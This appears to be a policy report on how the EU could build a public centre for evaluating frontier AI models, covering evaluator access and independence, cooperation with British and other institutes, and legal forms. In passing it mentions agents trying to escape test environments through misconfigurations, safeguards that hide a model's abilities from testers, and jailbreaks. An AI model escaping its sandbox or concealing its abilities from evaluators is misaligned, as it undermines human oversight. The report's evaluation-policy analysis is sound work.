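The final rules also don't explicitly mention access to a version of the model without safeguards, which Uuk had recommended. They do forbid any constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and the AI Office could reasonably apply this to safeguards that hide a model's abilities. To avoid an argument, it should name the version it wants in each decision. The rules on evaluations leave out Uuk's proposals for longer evaluations of complex models and a duty to publish a summary of the findings. Without that duty, the public might never see the work a centre does for the AI Office.

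The Commission may set up a standing list of experts through an open call and then choose from it without a new selection procedure each time. If a European centre's staff were on the list, they could start within days of a decision. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This makes it hard for a company to delay a test by objecting to the testers.

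Legal powers can force a company to give testers access to a model, but they are a poor way to get its engineers to volunteer what they know. Testers with compulsory access may not learn, for example, that the model works much better with a certain tool. The powers are therefore most useful as a backstop when a company refuses an agreement or the AI Office suspects it of hiding something.

### Access through paid evaluation

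A company that needs an external evaluator under the Code of Practice could also hire the centre, as the Commission intends for its planned evaluation capacity. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring such evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know the field they test, have the necessary technical skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clearer criteria, including on financial independence.

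According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to that workshop, these requirements apply to evaluators engaged by companies. Separate rules cover the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. A centre that did both kinds of work would have to meet both sets of rules, and an evaluator that qualifies to work for a developer might still be too close to that developer to work for the regulator.

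While there are so few evaluators, scoring them is more useful than passing or failing them, because the AI Office could accept a less experienced evaluator and give its findings less weight. But the company would still choose the evaluator. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing this. If their errors are independent and the company can try all three and use the most favourable result, it has a 49% chance of getting a clean report (1 − 0.8³). The Code makes this harder by requiring signatories to attach any available external reports, but a company could end an evaluation before a report was written. The AI Office could ask companies to register each evaluation before it begins.

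In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for the United States in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators would address that problem better than only rating them. However, a developer that pays its evaluator has a financial tie to it, so a strict ban on such ties would require someone else to pay.

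### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would assess the company's training process and finished models, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and made embedded evaluators one of five elements of proposed legislation. A legal requirement would matter for independence because a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

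In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels that the company is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
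| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and is also a partner in the consortium that helps the AI Office with these risks. This doesn't discredit its work for either client, but the Commission would have to consider its relationship with Anthropic before appointing SecureBio to evaluate a Claude model.

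Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR lacks a bank regulator's power. A bank can't remove its inspectors, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR has only Anthropic's consent and the threat of bad publicity.

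The AI Office wants to learn from these experiments. On 27 November it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The questions in the call include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, whether they should get notice of new training methods, how long a company may delay publication, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators. The workshop is only a consultation, but its results could affect what the Office regards as the state of the art, which signatories of the Code must match.

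### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much a company can share with outsiders without informing the public. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR interviewed staff and received benchmark scores for unreleased models to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project was separate from the embedded evaluations and began well before them.

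METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

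Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's own summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic left METR's general conclusions about risk alone but removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

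The public can see the estimate based on benchmark scores, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anyone who wants to predict whether the acceleration will continue needs that analysis.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a report meant to warn of a dangerous race could speed it up. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. A European centre could publish a redacted report and give the AI Office the full one, so at least one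 public body could check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

### How independence can fail

Fees are the most obvious danger, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's payments has a reason to please it. METR avoids them by relying on donations, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it still depends on them to some extent. A European centre could instead get a fixed public budget for several years and pay for its own computing. This would cost taxpayers money, but the tests are cheap compared with salaries. If the centre also worked for developers under the Code, they could pay standard fees into a common fund, so that no team's income depended on a particular client. Somebody would have to run that fund and set the fees.

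Staff who move between evaluators and companies bring valuable knowledge, but they may also go easy on a former or future employer. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The Commission's 12-month check on contracts is weaker, and its rules on experts don't stop them from joining a company they have just evaluated.

Uuk proposes tightening the rules gradually. Until August 2028, people could come straight from a developer, because there are too few other candidates. After that, a researcher who left OpenAI in January 2029, for example, couldn't evaluate any company's model for the Commission until January 2030. For another two years, the Commission would consider the old job only if the model came from OpenAI. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment ended before joining a developer.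 This is a sensible compromise, but the waiting period would make recruitment harder. A researcher with an offer from a frontier company would give up a year of a very high salary, so the centre might have to pay people during that year.

Control over publication has been the most disputed issue. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters let a company block publication of confidential information, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns could count as confidential.

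The centre's contracts should let it publish without the company's approval, but give the company a short, fixed period to request redactions on grounds listed in advance, such as customer data or instructions for an attack. The centre would mark each redaction and say whether it affected the conclusions. Companies might respond by sharing less. To avoid this, the centre could accept broader redactions in public reports in return for fuller reports to the AI Office.

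Fear of losing access is harder to detect because it may affect a report before the company has asked for any change. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the OpenAI agents. They also said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They deserve credit for being frank about this, but an evaluator shouldn't have to risk losing the next investigation by writing a blunt report.

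There is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too weak. Anthropic gave METR its deepest level of access five months later. But METR has an unusually strong reputation, and this is only one company. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control over findings and protection from retaliation.

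A public centre could get this protection from multi-year access agreements that a company can end only for listed reasons, such as a serious leak. If a company broke the agreement, the AI Office could use its legal powers where they apply. With this backing, the centre would be less afraid of offending companies, but companies would be more guarded because they would know that a voluntary test could lead to an investigation.

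### What companies risk

Companies have good reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. Even if each outside organisation had only a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten organisations would be almost 10%. Measures under discussion include having company employees observe evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers would discourage staff from speaking freely, so they would suit sessions with the most sensitive code better than interviews. A complete ban on working for rivals would make it harder for a European centre to compare companies, which is part of its job. The centre could instead assign a separate team to each developer and have a small group without access to trade secrets compare the results.

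Delay is also a problem. Anthropic releases a new version of Mythos every two or three months, so a four-week test before each release would take up much of the time between versions. An embedded evaluator could prepare while the company was still training the model, then repeat only the most important tests on the final version. The centre should also commit to a deadline and report what it has found by then, even if it needs more time with the model afterwards. Uuk is right that better evaluations often take longer, but a test with no end date would give companies a strong reason to refuse voluntary access.

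If a company has already paid for a good test of a model's biology skills, the centre could avoid duplicating it by checking the records and repeating a sample. It should run the whole test again only if the sample gave different results or the company had changed the model. A full repeat is most valuable when the first evaluator depended on the developer, so companies would save time by hiring evaluators the centre trusts.

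### Cooperation outside the tests

The centre and the companies could agree on how to test models even if they disagree about how dangerous the models are. In July 2026, AISI and other institutes published guidance on how evaluators should choose benchmarks, record their settings, score answers and improve elicitation. If developers followed the same guidance in their own tests, the centre could compare the results much more easily. But evaluators who discussed this with AISI noted that openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability, and they did not settle exactly what to share.

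Companies could also report near misses to the centre. They already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but near misses may be just as informative. A company that noticed an agent trying to leave its test environment could send the centre the logs, and the centre could warn other developers about the weakness without naming the company. Companies would probably report more near misses if the centre promised not to pass them to the AI Office. That promise would have to exclude anything the law requires companies to report, and perhaps repeated failures to fix the same problem.

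Secure facilities could solve some of the problems with deeper access. The Commission is building its own environments for testing advanced models, and developers could help check their security before sending anything. Evaluators could then run a model without the company seeing their questions. However, a building with the weights of several frontier models would be a very attractive target for foreign intelligence services. For most tests, it would be safer to leave the weights with the developer and use a protected connection, with the company's logging switched off. The centre would need its own copy mainly for tests with classified questions, or when it has reason to distrust the developer's computers.

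## How could it work with British, American and other institutes?

The EU already belongs to an international network of public bodies that test advanced AI. A European centre could use that membership to learn methods, compare results and avoid repeating other institutes' work. Confidential findings about particular models would be much harder to get. Companies share these with the British and American institutes, which can't punish them, whereas the AI Office can fine them.

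### The international network

The network began in November 2024. In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France therefore belongs both individually and through the EU. Germany and Italy joined the original agreement in Seoul but weren't on this list.

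The AI Office represents the EU in the international network of AI safety institutes. A 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations found that it was the only leading member with regulatory powers. The Commission had designed the office to enforce the AI Act, and added the role of EU safety institute when governments announced the network.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, through AISI. The new name omits "safety", a word the American centre had dropped from its own name in June. Governments with very different policies can work together on measurement and evaluation, since they can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what companies must do about it.

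According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should specify what they want to learn before they design a test, report each test separately, and check the results for serious errors even when money is short. They haven't agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The second question matters for the EU because the Code of Practice requires companies to work out such paths to harm. If a partner sent the AI Office a benchmark score without a risk model, the Office would have to develop one itself.

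### What the joint tests found

The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a "proof of concept" before the members first met, in San Francisco (the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a given text, and performance in several languages.

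The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the EU took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers also gave different grades from human reviewers, so an institute can't simply automate the grading. English and French were the only official EU languages among the ten, which leaves 22 for a European centre to add.

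The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists three problem areas: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Four months earlier, Thurnherr and colleagues had written that the Office had carried out no technical evaluations, so the network gave it useful practice.

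These exercises reveal little about how dangerous the best models are. In the third exercise, the participants cared more about problems with the methods than about the scores. The exercises used models that were already available and public benchmarks for the agents, so nobody had to share a company's secrets, which made cooperation easy. An exercise with an unreleased model would be a much harder test of the network.

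The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. The network can evidently develop methods without the United States, but most frontier developers are American.

### Four levels of engagement

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four levels at which the AI Office and AISI could work together:

| Level | Meaning | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
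| Collaboration | Staff from both bodies work on the same problem | The matter is urgent or too big for one body, and involves few secrets | Test a model together after its release |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to the other's | Results must be compatible, and security risks are low | Agree on who evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each body informs the other but doesn't expect it to change course | Both benefit from the same knowledge | Pass on incidents that companies have reported |
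| Separation | Each body works alone | The work involves secrets or different priorities, or cooperation costs too much | Test an unreleased model for threats to national security |

The brief also suggests that AISI develop new tests and study the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office standardises tests and builds them into regulation. This division made sense in March 2025, when only AISI had experience of testing models. If it became permanent, however, the EU would depend on Britain for the most difficult work. The two bodies could prevent that by adopting another of the brief's ideas and jointly paying researchers to rotate between their offices, which would bring some of AISI's practical knowledge to Brussels.

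One of the examples has become more difficult since then, because companies now have to report serious incidents to the AI Office and their reports may contain trade secrets. The AI Office could still warn AISI that agents are escaping through a certain kind of misconfiguration, but it couldn't simply forward a company's report.

### What governments have agreed since

In its July 2026 action plan, the European Commission calls the network "an important platform" for common evaluation methods. It also promises to prioritise model evaluation in its talks with partner countries and to promote cooperation on it in the G7. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* says the plan commits the AI Office to take part in the network. The plan's own wording is weaker, although the Office does take part. The plan's passage on international partners doesn't mention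 the planned evaluation capacity, so it is unclear whether the new testers would join the network themselves or rely on the AI Office to represent them.

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*. The Commission's written list of initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), is more cautious. In it, the Commission promises to "continue working with like-minded partners" but gives no countries, budget or deadline.

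Britain has since made more specific arrangements with two of its partners. On 13 October it renewed its partnership with Canada, under which the two countries will regularly exchange information on frontier models and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). On 12 November Britain and Norway said they would explore closer cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing and on the risks of advanced systems (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU doesn't appear to have signed anything comparable with Britain or Canada.

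Part of the British-Canadian arrangement would be hard to extend to the EU. The two governments plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. No EU country belongs to it, so a European centre might receive only the public version of a British finding while Canada receives the full one.

The leaders of six countries, including Finland, France and the Netherlands, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository that could include test protocols and results. They also promised early warning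 of serious cyber and AI control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

Neither the EU nor Britain was among the first signatories, though the declaration remains open. It is also voluntary, and the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. A common format would still help a European centre compare results from several countries. But if each company decides for itself what counts as sensitive, the repository may contain little about the most dangerous abilities.

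### What institutes can share with a regulator

Britain's AISI can credibly promise companies confidentiality because it has no power to punish them. If it told the AI Office about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the office could investigate the company once the model was on sale in Europe. The company might then refuse AISI's next voluntary test, so AISI has a reason to withhold such findings even if it wants to help the office.

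The AI Office faces a legal obstacle to sharing information with AISI. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but lets it exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so it is doubtful whether this exception covers them.

Many useful things don't involve a company's secrets, however:

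| Material | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Software, statistical methods and report templates | The institute that wrote them |
| Private tests and simulated networks | The institute that built them |
| Trends across several companies' models | The institute, if nobody can work out a company's own result |
| Tests of a released model through its public interface | The institute, subject to the company's terms of use |
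| Scores, transcripts or jailbreaks from an unreleased model or a version without safeguards | The company |
| Tests that contain state secrets | The government that owns the secrets |

Private tests may be the most valuable thing institutes can share without a company's consent. Networks like Zero Energy take months to build. If AISI and a European centre each built one and exchanged them, both would have two for little more than the work of building one. But each extra copy raises the risk of a leak, and developers might then train their models on the solution. The centre would need secure storage before anyone should trust it with such a test, and it would need something of its own to offer in return.

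Averages can also reveal information about companies that a report doesn't name. Suppose AISI reports that models from three unnamed companies succeeded in an average of 40% of attempts. If one of those companies knows its own model scored 20%, it can work out that the other two averaged 50%. Because there are so few frontier developers, institutes may have to publish broad ranges or wait until the models are no longer new.

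The simplest way to share confidential results is to ask the company for permission in advance. Companies already give such permission in merger cases, where they often sign waivers that let the Commission and American authorities discuss confidential documents about the same merger. They sign because they want quick and consistent decisions. An AI developer might sign a similar waiver if it meant one thorough test instead of two.

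The waiver could let AISI tell the AI Office about severe weaknesses once a model is on sale in Europe. The Office could use this information as a reason to run its own test, but not as evidence for a fine. Companies would find this easier to accept than unrestricted sharing. The Office would have to repeat some of AISI's work, but it would know which weaknesses to test for.

Sharing among institutes has some precedent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that when the two companies signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to both companies. But neither institute could fine them, so the plan doesn't show that companies would accept the same arrangement with the AI Office.

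A company could also pass on AISI's findings itself. If AISI was one of the company's external evaluators under the Code and gave it a written report, the company could send that report to the AI Office with its Model Report, without AISI breaking a promise. The company's agreement with AISI might still restrict what it can share, and companies might start to ask for oral feedback instead of written reports. The Office should therefore ask signatories to name the institutes that tested a model and to provide any reports.

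### Relying on partners or repeating their tests

Thurnherr and colleagues include mutual recognition among the possible forms of collaboration. The AI Office would accept a result from AISI as if the European centre had produced it, and AISI would accept the centre's results in the same way. This would save money and the time of scarce experts. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

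Working with other institutes would also help developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026), an American policy group, warns that if the EU's arrangements differ from its partners', companies may have to go through several inconsistent access and evaluation processes, which could delay tools that defenders need. This worry is reasonable, because if the American, British and European testers each took four weeks, one after another, a model would spend 12 weeks in testing.

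But if the institutes tested at the same time and used the same paperwork, they would remove most of that delay without reducing the number of evaluators. They could agree on one security review, one format for technical documents and one testing period before release. The company would then answer most questions once, and each institute could still reach its own conclusions.

Recognition should cover measurements but not decisions, because Thurnherr and colleagues expect each side to adapt its risk thresholds to its own priorities. The AI Office would also need to know exactly how AISI set up the test, because a result for one configuration may not apply to the version sold in Europe.

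The main scientific argument against relying on one evaluator is that it can be wrong. AISI's router mistake made Zero Energy too easy, and a different mistake could hide a danger. If two institutes each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If half of each institute's misses come from a flaw in a test they share, the chance is about 5%. An exact copy of AISI's test would therefore add much less protection than a different test of the same ability. Using the same test is still the best way to find out whether another laboratory can reproduce a result, so a European centre should run both kinds of test.

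A foreign government can also cut off an evaluator's access to models, as the White House's temporary objection to British testing showed. After Washington dropped the objection in October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But when reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If the EU had depended entirely on AISI, it would have lost its information when Britain did.

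A second laboratory in Europe wouldn't help if Washington cut off all foreigners again, as it did in June. The EU's legal powers would help with models on the European market, but for models sold only in the United States, CAISI might be the only public body with results to share.

How much the EU should rely on its partners depends on how it will use a result. It could use AISI's figures to track how quickly models are improving at hacking, since a small error would do little harm. When a company cites a British test in its Model Report, the centre could read the records, repeat a sample, and run different tests for the most serious risks. The Commission needs its own Article 92 evaluation to order a company to reduce a systemic risk. A confidential British result could prompt that evaluation but not replace it.

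## Should the centre be part of the regulator, and what would it need?

The EU could put its testers inside the AI Office or in a separate body. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which can already order a company to change or withdraw a model. In other fields, the EU often separates testing from enforcement. For example, the European Food Safety Authority assesses how dangerous a pesticide is, and the Commission and member states then decide whether to allow it.

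### Enlarging the AI Office

Good testers achieve little if nobody has to act on their results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the American centre, CAISI, seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the US government forced the model offline in June. The order resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, and CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on it. The centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but no company or federal department is legally obliged to listen to it.

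If the centre were part of the AI Office, its test results would lead to action much faster. A tester who found that a model could shut down a hospital's network could work with the Office's lawyers the next day to draft a binding request for the company's own test records. The Office would not have to negotiate a confidentiality agreement with a separate body, and the people who ran the test could explain it in court. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends placing government AI experts in units with decision-making authority, because their expertise has little effect without it.

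Companies would also have one organisation to deal with. In May the Commission couldn't say which of three EU bodies should receive OpenAI's cybersecurity model, and a separate centre would be a fourth.

The Office needs engineers in any case, to judge whether a company's Model Report is convincing. If the EU can attract only 60 good testers, it may be better to have them all in one place than to have 40 at a centre and 20 at the regulator.

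### Keeping the testers separate

A regulator has a stake in what its tests find. If the AI Office accepted a company's safety case and its own testers later found that the case had missed a serious danger, publishing the result would embarrass the Office. Once the Office has opened proceedings against a company, it has an incentive to find problems, because a test that found none would weaken its case. A separate centre would have less reason to prefer either result.

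Companies would probably talk more freely to a centre that can't punish them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers routinely break a model's safeguards, tell the company how they did it, and hear back about the repair. If the testers worked for the AI Office, the company's lawyers would want to review its messages before they were sent.

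Trade is another reason to keep the centre separate from the regulator. The Commission negotiates with Washington for the whole Union, and large EU fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump, according to AP. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten AI rules, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. There is no public evidence that the Commission has suppressed a test result to protect trade, but it has had few test results so far.

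Separating the centre from the regulator would not be enough, because CAISI doesn't regulate anyone and still lost control of its work. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher. In June officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. That order gave security agencies the job of developing a classified benchmarking process.

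Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and had alerted businesses to security flaws in Chinese models. But by November the centre had still not resumed publishing. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, officially because of coordination problems, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

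CAISI lacked protection in law. A European centre would need a founding act that gives its director a fixed term, its scientists the right to publish, and its budget some security for several years. The EU could write the same guarantees into the AI Act for a testing unit within the AI Office. They would be harder to defend, though, because the unit's staff would still report to the Commission.

The most convincing design is a separate centre that does most of the testing, with a smaller technical team at the AI Office that can question its results and use them. To avoid CAISI's fate, the centre should be able to send the Office a formal warning about any severe danger, and the Office should have to reply with reasons within two weeks. The drawback is some duplication, since perhaps 20 of the Office's engineers would need to know enough to repeat the centre's most important tests.

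### Doing without a new public body

Some people would object to both options and argue that the EU should instead require companies to hire good evaluators, check the evaluators' reports, and keep models off the market if the reports are poor. The EU has about 440 million consumers, and the Commission can make compliance with the AI Act a condition of selling to them. Private and non-profit evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI already have the skills to do the evaluations. In the objectors' view, a public centre would add little expertise because it would mostly recruit from the same few organisations.

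This would be cheaper and is probably right for routine tests, but it would work less well when two evaluators disagree. CFG points out that governments without their own experts find it hard to ask the right questions or choose between conflicting opinions. A draft American bill relies on private auditors but would also enlarge CAISI and have it license and oversee them, so even a system of private evaluators needs public officials who understand the tests.

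The EU also can't pressure a company by threatening to close the European market if the company isn't selling there, as with Mythos 5.1. Private evaluators depend on the developer for access in that case too. Governments are unlikely to give a private firm the classified material that some weapons tests need. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the centre small and let private evaluators do the standard work, but the EU would still need some testers of its own.

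### Five legal forms

| Form | Founding act | Time in a comparable case | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission unit | Commission decision | AI Office: under five months from decision to start | Yes, as part of the Commission |
| Joint Research Centre | Commission decision | European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency: opened five months after its law came into force | No, it advises |
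| EU agency | Regulation by the European Parliament and the Council | European Securities and Markets Authority: about 15 months from proposal to start; Anti-Money Laundering Authority: almost four years | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Contracted consortium | Contract or grant after a call | FAR.AI's contract: roughly half a year from bids to award | No, it advises |
| Institute run by willing states | Treaty, or a Commission decision at the states' request | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts: two years from signature to entry into force | No, it advises |

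A **Commission unit** is the quickest permanent form to create, but it may legally exist well before it can do its job. The Commission founded the AI Office in January 2024, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gives 16 June as its first working day. Yet the Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

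The **Joint Research Centre** is also part of the Commission, but it has a scientific culture and doesn't enforce the AI Act. It could host a testing laboratory under an internal decision. Its staff would be separate from those enforcing the Act, though companies might not see much difference, because the same commissioners are in charge of both.

An **EU agency** has its own legal personality, director and management board. Its founding regulation can protect its right to publish more firmly than a Commission decision can, because a later Commission could change the decision. But an agency can take years to set up. The EU created the securities authority quickly because a financial crisis had just happened and a committee of national regulators already existed. The anti-money-laundering authority is a more worrying precedent. The Commission proposed it in July 2021, it began work in July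 2025, and it won't supervise any bank directly until 2028. A regulation proposed in early 2027 could therefore produce a working AI centre in mid-2028 or not until 2031.

A consortium can start soonest with experienced people, which explains its appeal for the Commission's planned evaluation capacity. Its weakness is that its contract expires, so a government that disliked its findings could decline to renew it without having to dismiss anyone.

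Willing states could found an institute by treaty, as they did with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Britain belongs to that centre alongside many EU countries, and the EU could similarly invite Britain or Norway to join an AI institute. But the founding states signed the weather centre's treaty in 1973, and it produced its first regular forecasts only in 1979. A faster option is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for shared laboratories. One member state and two other member or associated countries can apply for it, and the Commission grants it legal personality without a new law. States that don't join can't block the consortium, but they have no automatic right to its confidential results.

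### Could an EU agency halt a model?

Hungary's proposed team of experts would have the power to stop work on a dangerous model. Whether the EU can give an agency that power depends mainly on two Court of Justice judgments.

In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a decision ordering it to pay a levy on scrap metal. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private-law bodies run the levy. The Court annulled the decision. It held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers if it sets objective criteria and supervises how the powers are used. It can't delegate wide discretion over policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution. It also can't delegate a power it doesn't have.

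The second case, decided in January 2014, concerned short selling, which is a way of betting that a share or bond will lose value. An EU regulation allowed the securities authority to ban it in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion, but the Court disagreed, for several reasons:

- The authority could act only against a threat to financial markets or the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately.
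- It had to consider whether a ban would work and whether the side effects would be disproportionate.
- It had to consult other bodies, and each ban was temporary and needed regular review.
- The decision required specialist expertise, and the courts could review it.

The Court thus accepted that an agency may make difficult judgments, provided the law closely limits them. It also noted that the EU's legislators had created the securities authority, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

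No court has applied these principles to an AI model, but they suggest where the limits are. Suppose a regulation let an agency suspend sales of a model for up to three months if the model took over test networks more often than a limit set by the Commission, the danger affected several member states, and neither the company nor the Commission had acted. The agency would also have to consult the AI Board. This power would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge because it closely resembles the short-selling power.

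Giving an agency the power to stop any model the experts consider "too dangerous" would probably fail under *Meroni*. The agency would have to weigh extra attacks on hospitals against the model's benefits for medicine or industry, with nothing in the law to guide it, and *Meroni* reserves that kind of policy choice for a responsible institution. A private consortium would be in an even weaker position than an agency. The Commission also could not delegate a power to stop development in a laboratory, because it has no such power itself.

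European banking law offers a way round the problem. When a large bank is failing, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a plan to wind it up or sell it. The Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to its discretionary parts. In 2017 it endorsed the plan for Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank, the same day. The Court ruled in 2024 that such a plan becomes legally binding only once the Commission endorses it. An AI centre could likewise recommend an emergency halt, and the Commission could have a day to accept or reject it.

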